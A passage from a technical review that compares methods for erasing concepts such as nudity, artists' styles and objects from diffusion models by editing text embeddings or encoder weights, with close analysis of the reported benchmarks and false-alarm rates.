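The middle term is an ordinary steering vector, the same for every token that receives it. The sparse space helps to choose this vector but doesn't make the edit more selective. The last term is unwanted reconstruction error from the autoencoder. Kamenetsky and colleagues write that a strength of zero gives back the original embedding, but this is exactly true only if the autoencoder reconstructs the embedding perfectly.

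Kamenetsky and colleagues tested SAEdit on 63 pictures of people with six to eight edits each, such as smiles, beards and changes of age. In a user study with 390 responses, participants preferred SAEdit overall in 70% or 71% of comparisons with Concept Sliders (the trained add-ons above) and with two ways of using the editing model Flux Kontext. They preferred it in 93% of comparisons with FluxSpace, which edits the generator's internal activations. Their preference was weaker for how well SAEdit preserved the original picture, at 59% to 73%. Timing accounts for some of this preservation, as it does in Ekin and Gandelsman's work. In one example, the vector from 100 pairs made a woman look angry but also changed her hair colour and necklace. Her original hair colour and necklace returned only when the researchers delayed the edit until later denoising steps.

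The same vectors also worked in Stable Diffusion 3.5, another generator that uses T5. Kamenetsky and colleagues show this only with examples, but it suggests that the directions reflect how T5 represents the attributes rather than something specific to Flux.

Editing one concept sometimes changed another. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder can't separate concepts that are linked in the underlying model. The examples don't show whether the text encoder or the image generator causes this.

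### Two vectors for one smile

Kamenetsky and colleagues justify SAEdit's autoencoder by arguing, with two examples, that a plain difference between T5 embeddings distorts the scene. Ekin and Gandelsman found that plain differences work well if one picks the right tokens. In their test, SAEdit changed the pictures less but also produced less of the intended edit. For local edits it gained 0.32 at a distance of 0.09, compared with 0.43 at 0.16 for their vectors, so the two methods mainly differ in how they balance edit strength against preserving the picture. For styles SAEdit barely worked, with a gain of 0.06. SAEdit may have been at a disadvantage, though, because Ekin and Gandelsman had to construct the prompt pairs for most of its concepts themselves, and its autoencoder had been trained mostly on captions of people.

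Ekin and Gandelsman also compared the two methods' vectors. Their cosine similarity was 0.03 for a smile and −0.01 for anime style, hardly more than for two random directions in T5's 4,096 dimensions. They conclude that there are several valid ways to build a steering vector. This could make erasure harder. Projecting one smile vector out of the other would remove only about 0.1% of its squared length, so an edit that blocked one direction could leave the other able to produce the same smile.

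A low cosine doesn't prove that the routes are separate. Each vector might be the sum of the same true smile direction, with length 1, and an unrelated part with length 5. If the unrelated parts are perpendicular to each other and to the smile direction, the cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. Removing the shared direction would then disable both routes. To settle this, one would have to remove one vector from the embeddings of prompts that mention a smile and check whether the generated images still show one.

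### Subtracting nudity

Kim and Ghadiyaram tried to remove concepts. They trained an autoencoder on the rows of CLIP's matrix after layer 10 of 12 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It has 3,072 units, four times the length of a token embedding, with $k = 32$. They used no images or labels in training, but they took the training prompts from I2P and later tested the method on the same prompts. The stated training length amounts to about 1,100 passes through those prompts, even if each pass used all 77 rows of every prompt.

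To steer, they write the concept as a short text $C$, here a list of nine terms that starts with "naked, nude, bare". They run the list through CLIP up to the same layer, which gives a matrix $x_C$, and then through the autoencoder:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\lambda\,\text{ENC}(x_C)\bigr)$$

A negative $\lambda$ moves the embedding away from the concept. The shift is added row by row, so the fifth token of any prompt receives the shift computed from the fifth token of the list. The list fills only about 20 rows of the shift, and the remaining rows, more than 50, come from its end-of-text embeddings. The edit therefore changes the end-of-text rows that summarize the user's prompt as well as the rows for its words. This probably helps, since Li and colleagues could remove a man's glasses only by clearing them from both.

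With $\lambda = -0.5$, the share of I2P pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% (about 837 pictures) to 0.36% (17 pictures). For adversarial prompts, Kim and Ghadiyaram used $\lambda = -0.7$, and the average rate across four sets of these prompts fell from 87.05% to 4.28%.

A simple alternative is a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid, which Stable Diffusion uses in place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. This alone lowered the I2P rate to 0.74%, so the autoencoder's advantage there is about 18 pictures out of 4,703. The advantage is larger on adversarial prompts, where negative prompting still let through 26.98%. MACE, which retrains the generator, reached 1.68%, but its CLIP score on COCO captions was lower. All four prompt sets are fixed, so an attacker who searched for prompts against the steered model might do better.

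Violence was harder to remove. At the best layer, 43.73% of the pictures from violent prompts still showed violence. At layers 4, 6 and 8, between 82% and 86% did, which fits Diffusion Lens's finding that the later layers complete much of a prompt's meaning.

### Whether single units did the work

When steering, Kim and Ghadiyaram turn off the Top-$k$ step because it discarded information needed for both picture quality and removal. Every unit with a positive value then contributes to the shift, not just 32, so the drop in nudity doesn't show that a few units hold the concept. A larger autoencoder did slightly worse, with an I2P rate of 0.53% for 49,152 units compared with 0.36% for 3,072.

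It is worth asking what the autoencoder adds at all. If it rebuilt $x_C$ perfectly, the formula would reduce to

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda\,(x_C - b_{\text{pre}})$$

This is a steering vector made from a single prompt, with the autoencoder's bias as the neutral point. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried this version, and in their examples it either left some nudity or damaged the picture. So the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the concept seems to work better than the original embedding, perhaps because it leaves out material unrelated to nudity. However, they show only a few pictures and don't test the obvious alternative, a vector averaged over many contrasting pairs.

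### One shift for every prompt

The shift in the steering formula depends on $C$ and $\lambda$ but not on the user's prompt. A request for a bicycle gets the same push away from nudity as a request for a nude. Take the earlier example in three dimensions, with the concept along the first coordinate, and suppose the shift subtracts 3:

| Prompt | Before | After the fixed shift | After projection |
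|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | (3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| More explicit nude | (5, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Bicycle | (0, 1, 2) | (−3, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |

The fixed shift removes the concept exactly only when a prompt contains the expected amount of it. It leaves some of the concept in the second prompt and moves the bicycle prompt to a point where ordinary prompts may never lie. Projection gives identical results for the three prompts only because the example omits their other differences. In CLIP, the two layers after the edit also respond differently to each prompt, so the shift is not quite uniform when it reaches the generator.

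Scores on COCO captions got modestly worse. FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8 (the CLIP scores quoted earlier would be 100 times larger on this scale). These scores measure the effect of steering only if it was on when the model generated the COCO images, which it almost certainly was. Kim and Ghadiyaram state that they applied nudity removal to COCO prompts for a set of example images, and without steering the model would be Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same scores apart from sampling noise. They don't give the steering strength, so the scores may not apply to the stronger setting they used against adversarial prompts.

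They also showed 22 people pairs of harmless pictures, one from the original model and one steered away from nudity. Participants preferred the steered picture 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. But they judged only how realistic, clear and pleasing the pictures were, so the study would not detect a good picture of the wrong thing. Averages over COCO captions could also hide damage to a small group of prompts close to nudity, such as those for swimmers or classical statues.

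SAEdit and the embedding interpolation method avoid part of the problem by editing only tokens that someone has chosen. This is reasonable when a user wants a smile on a particular face. A safety edit needs an automatic check for whether a prompt contains the concept, and the formula in *Concept Steerers* doesn't include one.

### Features that related concepts share

Units can also respond to more than one concept. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, trace this to the training objective. Only a few units can be active at once, so using one unit for two attributes that often occur together frees up another and loses little accuracy. If most Van Gogh prompts in the training data asked for oil paintings, one unit might represent both, and suppressing it would also weaken other painters' oil paintings.

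They give an example from SAeUron, a method that puts a sparse autoencoder inside the generator. When it erased dogs in cartoon style, it also damaged flowers in cartoon style. To prevent this, they add a loss that pulls together the activations of pictures of the same concept and pushes apart those of different concepts. This requires labelled concepts during training, and part of the appeal of an autoencoder is that it finds concepts without labels. The evidence comes from the generator's activations, but the incentive to share units between concepts comes from the reconstruction loss, so it applies equally to text embeddings.

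### Detecting a concept and editing it

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that sparse units are good for finding a concept but bad for editing it. They too worked on the generator, examining four autoencoders attached to cross-attention layers in the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo. They mention *Concept Steerers* only as related work.

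The units located objects in the half-finished pictures well, but steering with them often damaged the pictures. At each method's median strength, between 18.8% and 83.7% of the edited values fell outside the range of the generator's normal activations. A vision-language model found artefacts, such as grey blobs or flat areas of colour, in 43% to 61% of the edited pictures, compared with 1% or 2% of the unedited ones. The usual scores can be high even when many pictures have artefacts. SAEmnesia, one of the four methods, had an unlearning accuracy of 94.65% on UnlearnCanvas, but about half its pictures had artefacts.

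Cassano and colleagues then used the same units only as detectors. Where a unit detected the unwanted object, they replaced the activations for that patch and its neighbours with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. For SAEmnesia, artefacts fell from 49.8% to 15.5%, while unlearning accuracy fell only to 91.37%. Human judges preferred the replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that favoured one version. The artefacts therefore came mostly from how the methods edited, rather than from a failure to find the object.

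The mathematics carries over to text embeddings. Two of the four methods add a multiple of a decoder column to the activations, as *Concept Steerers* does, and the other two replace the activations with the decoder's output, as SAEdit does. Subtraction is awkward in either setting because a unit's value is never negative in training, so a negative multiple requires a combination that the decoder never had to produce. Cassano and colleagues also cite studies of language models, which are more similar to text encoders. In one, steering with sparse units did worse than much simpler methods. In another, it harmed performance on unrelated tasks whichever units the researchers changed.

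It is unclear how often text embeddings suffer the same damage. The methods that edit inside the generator multiply units by factors as large as −30 or −40 and repeat the edit during denoising. Kim and Ghadiyaram subtract at most 0.7 times the concept's own activations, once, before denoising begins, and their participants saw no loss of quality in harmless pictures. But strong pushes on text embeddings do produce artefacts, which is why Ekin and Gandelsman need their search. None of the three text-embedding studies reports how many edited embeddings fall outside the normal range, which would test this directly.

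Kaplan and colleagues did something roughly similar to patch replacement, but with prompts. They swapped in embeddings from a clean prompt, which changed the generated image from a pedestrian crossing back to a zebra. For a similar edit, an autoencoder trained on text embeddings could detect the rows that contain nudity, and the edit would replace them with the corresponding rows of an anchor prompt. It would leave a prompt for a bicycle unchanged.

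## Removing a concept from a prompt's embedding by projection

Several methods combine an edit of the prompt embedding with the automatic check that a safety edit needs. They leave all weights unchanged and follow roughly the same steps:

1. Encode several phrases for the concept, such as "pornography" and "sexual acts", and take the directions they span as the concept subspace.
2. Encode the user's prompt and check whether it contains the concept, and perhaps in which tokens.
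3. If it does, remove the part of the embedding that lies in the subspace.
4. Pass the result to the generator.

The third step is the projection from the earlier example, with several directions instead of one. If the columns of a matrix $C$ are the embeddings of the phrases, then

$$P_C = C\,(C^{\top} C)^{-1} C^{\top}$$

picks out the part of a vector inside the subspace, and $(I - P_C)\,h$ is what remains of $h$ after the edit.

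The check that decides which prompts to edit matters as much as the projection. If it misses a prompt, the concept reaches the generator intact, and a false alarm changes a harmless prompt. Because most prompts are harmless, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 asks for nudity, a check that catches it but also flags 1% of the others will edit about eleven prompts, about ten of them harmless.

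Projection usually changes the embedding of a harmless prompt that was flagged by mistake, because a subspace built from raw phrase embeddings includes part of the large component that all CLIP embeddings share.

### Finding the tokens to change

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, test each token by leaving it out. They average the embeddings of all the other tokens, which gives $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and measure how much of this average lies outside the concept subspace. If the prompt moves away from the concept when token $i$ is missing, that token was probably pulling it closer. SAFREE flags the token if

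$$\lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \rVert \;>\; (1+\alpha)\,\operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i}\, \lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus j} \rVert, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

A made-up prompt with three tokens shows how the rule behaves. The concept is the first coordinate, and all three embeddings have length 2:

| Token | Embedding | Residual without it | Mean of the other two residuals | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
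| nude | (1.6, 1.2, 0) | 1.41 | 1.38 | yes |
| woman | (0, 2, 0) | 1.17 | 1.51 | no |
| garden | (0, 0, 2) | 1.60 | 1.29 | yes |

The rule flags "nude", but it flags "garden" by a wider margin. It detects the concept only indirectly, because the residual leaves out the concept's own coordinate. A token with a large component along the concept has less length left in other directions, but a token that merely differs from its neighbours, like "garden", can give the same result. The rule also compares tokens only with others in the same prompt, so it can flag a token in a prompt that has nothing to do with nudity.

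SAFREE then replaces the flagged tokens with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\mathcal{I}}\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

where $P_{\mathcal{I}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the leave-one-out averages. This is the same as the space spanned by the prompt's own token embeddings. The second projection is meant to keep the result close to the kind of input the generator knows. It can also bring back some of the concept. If a prompt's only tokens are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), removing the first coordinate from the first token gives (0, 1, 0), and projecting that back into the prompt's space gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Half of the concept has returned.

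The strength of the edit is the number of denoising steps that use the edited embedding:

$$t' = \gamma \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(1 - \cos(p,\, p_{\text{proj}})\bigr), \qquad \gamma = 10$$

The generator gets the edited embedding up to step $t'$, rounded, and the original one after that. The more the projection changes the prompt, the longer the edit lasts, but the range is small, from 5 steps at a cosine of 1 to 7 at a cosine of 0. Even such a short edit works, which is consistent with the finding of Yi and colleagues that the text sets the overall shapes in the first few steps.

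SAFREE also works inside the generator. During the edited steps, it weakens coarse image features that are stronger under the edited embedding than under the original one, so its results don't come from the embedding edit alone.

### What SAFREE removes

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts. These are the shares of prompts that still led to nudity, next to those for MACE, which retrains the generator:

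| Prompts | Unedited | SAFREE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 28.2% | 17.6% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 38.4% | 14.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 58.5% | 18.3% |

MACE removed more but did more harm to ordinary pictures. Its CLIP score on COCO captions was 29.4, compared with 31.1 for SAFREE and 31.3 for the unedited model. SAFREE also lowered the score only from 0.803 to 0.790 on TIFA, which has a model answer questions about whether a picture matches its caption. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can still get past SAFREE if they only imply the unsafe content or build up to it in stages.

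One ablation separates the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of projecting them. With the flagged tokens replaced by null embeddings, 43.0% of the P4D prompts and 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still led to nudity. Across the versions with projection, the rates ranged from 38.4% to 46.1% on P4D and from 58.5% to 59.8% on MMA-Diffusion. So once SAFREE had found the tokens, overwriting them removed about as much nudity as projecting them. Projection had a small advantage in picture quality, with a CLIP score of 31.1 for the complete method and 30.9 with null embeddings.

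### Scoring the prompt as a whole

Flagging single tokens is risky in CLIP because self-attention copies a concept into other rows, including the end-of-text rows. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, make this argument against token-level methods and edit the whole prompt embedding instead. They encode the concept's name and subtract the embedding of the empty prompt, which gives a concept direction $\Delta e$. The cosine $\alpha_c$ between the user's prompt embedding and this direction then becomes a presence score:

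$$\hat\rho = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\alpha_c - \beta}{\gamma}\right), \qquad e' = e - \hat\rho\,\Delta e$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.02, and Xiong and colleagues choose $\beta$ separately for each task from the cosines of prompts with and without the concept. If the score is below 0.5, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. A cosine of $\beta$ gives a score of 0.5, $\beta + 0.02$ gives 0.73, and $\beta + 0.06$ gives 0.95. If two nearly identical prompts fall on either side of $\beta$, one can therefore get no edit while the other gets half of the full edit.

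This is a subtraction and has the same weakness as the fixed shift in *Concept Steerers*. The score reduces the problem, since most harmless prompts should get no shift, but a false alarm still does more harm than it would with projection.

To remove several concepts at once, Xiong and colleagues join the names of those that pass the check into one text, such as "gull, sparrow", and subtract the direction for that text. Subtracting the gull and sparrow directions separately would twice remove what the two birds have in common, which would make images of other birds worse.

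Their theorem guarantees that the score is accurate if, with rare exceptions, prompts with the concept have cosines at least $\epsilon$ above $\beta$ and other prompts have cosines at least $\epsilon$ below it. With $\gamma = 0.02$, $\epsilon$ has to be about 0.06 for the score to come within 0.05 of the correct value, 0 or 1. The exceptions are the check's misses and false alarms, so the theorem assumes that the check is reliable.

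For objects and nudity, Xiong and colleagues also use an image detector. If the first picture still shows the concept, they add it to the list and edit the prompt's embedding again, more strongly. This deals with concepts that the prompt never mentions, such as trees that the generator adds when the prompt mentions a road. The edit still changes only the text vectors, but the decision to make it also depends on the generated image.

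They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Target | Measure of the concept | Before | After | Image detector used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten objects | recognised, plain prompts | 99.1% | 1.5% | yes |
| One of ten objects | recognised, paraphrases | 87.2% | 2.0% | yes |
| Nudity | body parts detected, I2P | 751 | 1 | yes |
| 100 artists | CLIP score with the artist's prompt | 29.63 | 20.75 | no |

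A typical paraphrase for "airplane" was "a sleek jetliner flying through clear skies", so the method does more than match words. These figures don't show how much of this is due to the text check and how much to the image detector. The results for 100 celebrities don't depend on the detector. After the edit, a face classifier recognised the erased celebrities in about 0.5% of their pictures and 100 others in about 93.6% of theirs.

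The detector was also switched off for the adversarial prompts. Ring-A-Bell succeeded with four of 380 prompts (1.05%), and UnlearnDiffAtk with none. Xiong and colleagues attribute these low success rates to the presence score. Farashah and colleagues write that edits made at inference time remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which is true of SAFREE. Semantic Surgery may be an exception, but so far the evidence comes from its own developers.

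### Aliases in template prompts

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, build the subspace more carefully with a method called SIRUS. It puts several names (aliases) for the concept into template prompts such as "a clip featuring [alias]" and keeps only the embeddings of the alias tokens. It then subtracts the average of these embeddings and takes the leading singular directions, $b_1, \dots, b_K$, as the basis of the subspace. These are the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most.

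Subtracting the average first removes what the aliases' embeddings have in common. Suppose two aliases have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), which share the first coordinate. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the only singular direction is the second coordinate, which is how the aliases differ. SIRUS can add the average as an extra direction, which would restore the first coordinate but also bring in whatever all embeddings share.

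The check has several levels. SIRUS first looks for an exact match with an alias. It then looks for tokens that point in a similar direction to one of the basis vectors:

$$s_\ell = \max_k \left\langle \frac{e_\ell}{\lVert e_\ell \rVert},\, b_k \right\rangle, \qquad e'_\ell = e_\ell - \alpha_\pi \sum_{k=1}^{K} \langle e_\ell, b_k \rangle\, b_k$$

The second formula edits a flagged token, and $\alpha_\pi$ sets the strength of the edit according to the kind of evidence. If neither test finds anything, a fallback can flag a limited number of weaker candidates. Harmless prompts will usually reach this fallback, since they contain no alias and nothing very similar to one. Among tokens flagged by similarity, SIRUS also makes the edit stronger when the similarity is lower. This may help with veiled requests, but it means the least certain matches get the strongest edits.

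SIRUS also intervenes during denoising. It predicts the noise for a reference prompt that contains the concept and for the edited prompt, then subtracts part of the difference from the final prediction, much as a negative prompt would.

Chen and Feng tested SIRUS on CogVideoX, a text-to-video model, with prompts for five concepts. They sampled 16 frames from each video and counted the removal as a success if fewer than four showed the concept. The success rate was 94% for Van Gogh's style, 80% for nudity and for garbage trucks, 50% for parachutes and 48% for churches. The average score on VBench, a set of video quality measures, fell from 0.834 to 0.818. Chen and Feng tested only prompts for the concept being removed, so they didn't measure false alarms.

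They did remove the components one at a time, using nudity as the target:

| Version | Successful removals | Frames with nudity | Frames that kept the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 15.9% | 78.5% |
| Without the projection | 62% | 31.2% | 75.4% |
| Without the multi-level check | 56% | 34.4% | 81.4% |
| Without the subtraction during denoising | 42% | 47.6% | 87.9% |

Removing the check lowered the success rate slightly more than removing the projection did. The success rates are all even percentages, which suggests about 50 videos per version, so 56% and 62% may be only three videos apart. The check and the projection therefore seem about equally important. The subtraction during denoising matters more than either, and it happens in the generator, so SIRUS is weaker evidence for editing embeddings than its headline figures suggest.

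### Signs of false alarms

Yoon and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for SAFREE, but their test on painters gives a strong hint of it. They erased Van Gogh and had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, name the painter of each picture from five candidates. GPT-4o named the correct painter for 35% of the Van Gogh pictures and 85% of the other four painters' pictures, both down from 95%.

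They also measured how much the pictures changed, using the LPIPS distance from the unedited model's pictures. When they erased Van Gogh, the distance was 0.42 for him and 0.31 for the other artists. When they erased Kelly McKernan, a living artist, it was 0.40 for her and 0.39 for the others. If SAFREE flags no token, it leaves the embedding alone, and the picture should be identical when the starting noise is the same. SAFREE must therefore have flagged tokens in many prompts for painters it was not asked to erase. Most of those painters remained recognisable, so these mistaken edits usually changed the picture without destroying the style.

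SAFREE already computes a prompt's distance from the nudity subspace, which might make a better check, but it doesn't use this distance to decide whether to act. In Yoon and colleagues' analysis, COCO captions lay clearly further from the subspace than Ring-A-Bell prompts did. A first step that let distant prompts pass would probably prevent many false alarms, though a prompt that only hints at nudity might pass as well.

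For Semantic Surgery, the COCO scores serve as an indirect measurement, since the method doesn't change a prompt that passes the check:

| Erased | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| 100 artists | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| 100 celebrities | about 14.45 | about 31.34 |
| Nudity | 12.2 | 30.75 |

With 100 artists on the list, both scores match the unedited model's to two decimals. The check apparently fired on almost none of the 30,000 captions, which rarely mention painters. It also distinguished listed artists from others, since the CLIP score for 100 unlisted artists fell only from 28.90 to 28.84. With nudity as the target, both scores changed noticeably, so the text check or the image detector must have fired on many harmless captions. The lower FID means the pictures became more like real photographs overall, but the lower CLIP score means they matched their captions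 less well.

These differences make sense because a painter's name is a distinctive string of tokens, while nudity overlaps with swimming, sport and medicine. Objects seem to fall in between. Removing cats left recognition of the other nine objects unchanged at 86% of pictures, but removing cars lowered it from 87.6% to 79.8%. The ten objects include trucks, which may be close enough to cars to trigger the check.

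### Tests by rival developers

SAFREE is the only one of the three that competitors have tested, with mixed results. On I2P, Xiong and colleagues counted 82 exposed body parts with SAFREE and 751 without it, an 89% reduction. This is consistent with SAFREE's own paper, which reported a fall from 17.8% to 3.4%. But on Ring-A-Bell, they measured an attack success rate of 55.8%, nearly five times the published 11.4%.

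The two tests may have used different prompts, but generally harder prompts can't explain the gap, because MACE did better in the second test (3.95%) than in the first (7.6%). SAFREE's settings may have differed, or its check may miss a kind of prompt that was more common in the second set.

There is a similar gap for video. Yoon and colleagues found that adding SAFREE to CogVideoX reduced the share of unsafe videos generated from sexual prompts from about 76% to 30%. Chen and Feng, using different prompts and a different detector, found nudity in 48% of their videos with SAFREE. Like Xiong and colleagues, they were promoting their own method, so neither comparison is fully independent. Lee and colleagues, who also have a competing method, include SAFREE among the methods that still have difficulty combining thorough removal with good image quality.

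These methods also add time to the generation of every image. SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image in its developers' test, compared with 6.78 for UCE, which changes the generator's weights once and adds no time afterwards.

### What survives in an edited prompt

The clearest evidence that a concept can be edited in the vectors comes from Semantic Surgery's tests without the image detector. These tests changed only the embedding, yet the generator stopped producing recognisable images of 100 celebrities. A simple subtraction was enough to make the information that selected their faces unusable.

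It is harder to tell whether the subtraction removed anything else. Good scores on harmless prompts mostly reflect the check, because prompts it doesn't flag reach the generator unedited. An edit that replaced every flagged prompt with noise would get the same scores. Testing whether the edit is precise requires examining how much of the other content in flagged prompts remains. The artist prompts can't show this, because "Image in the style of" followed by a name specifies no other content. A low CLIP score on these prompts could mean a picture in some other style or a picture of nothing in particular.

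Chen and Feng's test on nudity comes closer, because they checked whether the person was still there. On CogVideoX, SAFREE kept the person in 75.2% of the frames that had shown one, about the same as SIRUS. On adversarial prompts, SAFREE left nudity in 14% of videos, compared with 24% for SIRUS, but it kept the person in only 25.7% of the frames, compared with 72.9%. Much of SAFREE's apparent success therefore came from removing people along with the nudity.

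## Changing the encoder's weights

Most prompts are harmless, so methods that edit a prompt's embedding need to check whether each prompt should be edited. Developers can avoid this check by changing the encoder's weights instead, which adds no time to generating a picture. Because the new weights process every prompt, they have to produce a different embedding for "a nude woman" but almost the same embedding as before for "a bicycle". The methods differ mainly in how they keep the embeddings of harmless prompts from changing much.

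### Early edits

Two methods each rewrite a single matrix. ReFACT (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) works similarly to ROME, changing a feed-forward matrix in CLIP to update facts such as who holds an office. Diff-QuickFix (Basu and colleagues, 2023) changes the output matrix of the first layer's self-attention. To erase Van Gogh, it solves for a matrix that treats his name as the original matrix treats "painting". The solution is exact and needs no gradual training, so the edit is about 1,000 times faster than retraining the whole model, according to Lee and colleagues.

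Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, changed many more weights, each by a tiny amount. A diffusion model normally learns by predicting the noise $\varepsilon$ that someone has added to a captioned picture. With $\Phi$ for the generator's prediction, $\tau_\theta$ for the encoder and $y$ for the caption, training lowers the loss

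$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \varepsilon - \Phi(z_t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \bigr\rVert^2$$

To erase a concept such as the Eiffel Tower, Fuchi and Takagi take four photographs of it with captions that name it, freeze the generator, and adjust the encoder to raise the noise-prediction loss on those images. The loss has no upper limit and no term for preserving other concepts, so the only way to protect them is to stop early. Fuchi and Takagi stop after eight updates for a proper noun and ten for a common noun. Erasing Van Gogh's style took seven or eight seconds.

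The method doesn't need an anchor prompt. After the edit, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced other towers for Eiffel Tower prompts, an ordinary dog for Snoopy, and something like other fruit for bananas. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that a small change moves an embedding to a nearby concept. The results also depend on the photographs used for the edit. With two photographs, the Eiffel Tower still appeared in some pictures, and with four generated pictures instead of real ones, the prompts produced buildings rather than towers. The method failed to remove churches and parachutes. Fuchi and Takagi suspect that "church" covers too large a region of the embedding space for a small change to move an embedding out of it.

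The edits also affected some neighbouring concepts. When Fuchi and Takagi erased Monet's style, the CLIP score for Monet prompts fell from 0.276 to 0.179, and the score for Van Gogh prompts fell more than half as much, from 0.264 to 0.207. After they erased the Eiffel Tower, Tokyo Tower's score fell about half as much as the Eiffel Tower's, while the Arc de Triomphe's hardly changed. They distrust the CLIP score as a measure of erasure because a picture unrelated to the prompt gets the best erasure score.

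### Do the feed-forward layers hold the concept?

Fuchi and Takagi normally update the feed-forward parts of all layers plus the last layer's self-attention. To see which weights mattered, they tried to erase Snoopy by training different parts. Snoopy still appeared in the pictures when they trained only the first layer's self-attention, whether they changed its output matrix alone or all four matrices. Training only the feed-forward parts removed him by the end of the fifth epoch, and also training the last layer's self-attention removed him sooner. They infer that CLIP, like language models, stores its knowledge mainly in the feed-forward parts.

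This seems to contradict Diff-QuickFix, which erases styles and objects by changing only the matrix that failed here. The difference is probably due to the size of the change. Ten updates at Fuchi and Takagi's learning rate can move each weight by only about 0.0001, while Diff-QuickFix's exact solution can move it as far as necessary. CLIP's twelve feed-forward parts contain nearly 100 times as many weights as the first layer's output matrix, so they can change the output much more when each weight can move only slightly. The experiment therefore shows where small changes are effective, which may have little to do with where the knowledge is stored.

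### Why the first layer alone is a poor place for the loss

Lee and colleagues first tested Diff-QuickFix on nudity, using 931 prompts from I2P and 1,000 COCO captions. They also tried a more aggressive version, borrowed from a method for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. This version trains the first layer so that its feed-forward output for nudity terms points in random directions.

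| Edit to the first layer | Pictures with nudity | CLIP score | LPIPS from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81% | 0.310 | – |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 | 0.34 |
| Random targets | 0.75% | 0.187 | 0.60 |

The random targets almost eliminated nudity, but they also removed most of the connection between captions and pictures. Lee and colleagues explain this with the "bag of concepts" that Diffusion Lens found in early layers. They say that scrambling the parts that "naked" shares with other prompts scrambles those prompts too.

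Their method, HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), keeps the first layer as the only place where weights change and moves the loss to the last layer. They encode a phrase for the concept, compare the last layer's vectors with chosen targets, and work backwards through the eleven frozen layers to find the change in the first layer that would bring the vectors closer. The loss for a prompt with $T$ positions is

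$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl\lVert h_t - c\, g_t \bigr\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $g_t$ is its target and $c$ sets the strength. More exactly, $h_t$ is what the last layer's self-attention adds to the row, and the rest of the row enters the loss only through its effect on that term.

### Two kinds of target

HiRM-R uses random targets, so nobody has to choose what should replace the concept. It draws a random vector for each position, scales it to length one and sets $c$ to 500.

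HiRM-S uses the vectors of another prompt, with $c = 1$. The target for "Van Gogh" could be "painting". Nudity has no obvious replacement, so Lee and colleagues construct one. They subtract the vectors for prompts such as "woman in the apartment" from those for "naked woman in the apartment", which leaves a nudity vector $v_t$ for each position. They then subtract it from the vector $z_t$ of a prompt about nudity:

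$$g_t = z_t - v_t$$

This is again a steering vector, but HiRM-S uses it only in training, and the encoder's new weights reproduce its effect. Constructed targets also work for styles. In tests on five UnlearnCanvas styles, they removed the style from every picture and preserved the other styles about as well as a named replacement did.

HiRM-S and HiRM-R use different targets for the start token, which has the same vector in every prompt because of CLIP's causal mask. The HiRM-S target is that same vector, so the method leaves the token alone. HiRM-R pulls the start token towards a random vector, as it does every other token. To the extent that this succeeds, it changes the first row of every prompt embedding, including the empty prompt's. This may be one reason why HiRM-S preserves ordinary pictures slightly better.

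Lee and colleagues report a training time of 1.6 seconds per concept. For nudity, they train on one prompt, a list of nine terms such as "naked" and "topless", for 50 epochs with HiRM-R or 25 with HiRM-S. They include no harmless prompts, so any protection for the bicycle comes from restricting the change to one layer and choosing that change by its effect at the end of the encoder.

### What the layer test shows

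To check at what depth to apply the loss, Lee and colleagues still trained the first layer with random targets but took $h_t$ from different depths. They measured nudity on the 931 prompts and the CLIP score, multiplied here by 100, on the 1,000 captions. The unedited model's CLIP score is about 31.0.

| Layer used in the loss | Nudity, feed-forward output | CLIP score | Nudity, self-attention output | CLIP score |
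|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 18.72 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.32% | 18.70 | 3.65% | 25.76 |
| 3 | 0.86% | 17.96 | 1.72% | 27.18 |
| 4 | 2.26% | 22.80 | 3.76% | 27.49 |
| 10 | 11.60% | 29.99 | 4.40% | 30.09 |
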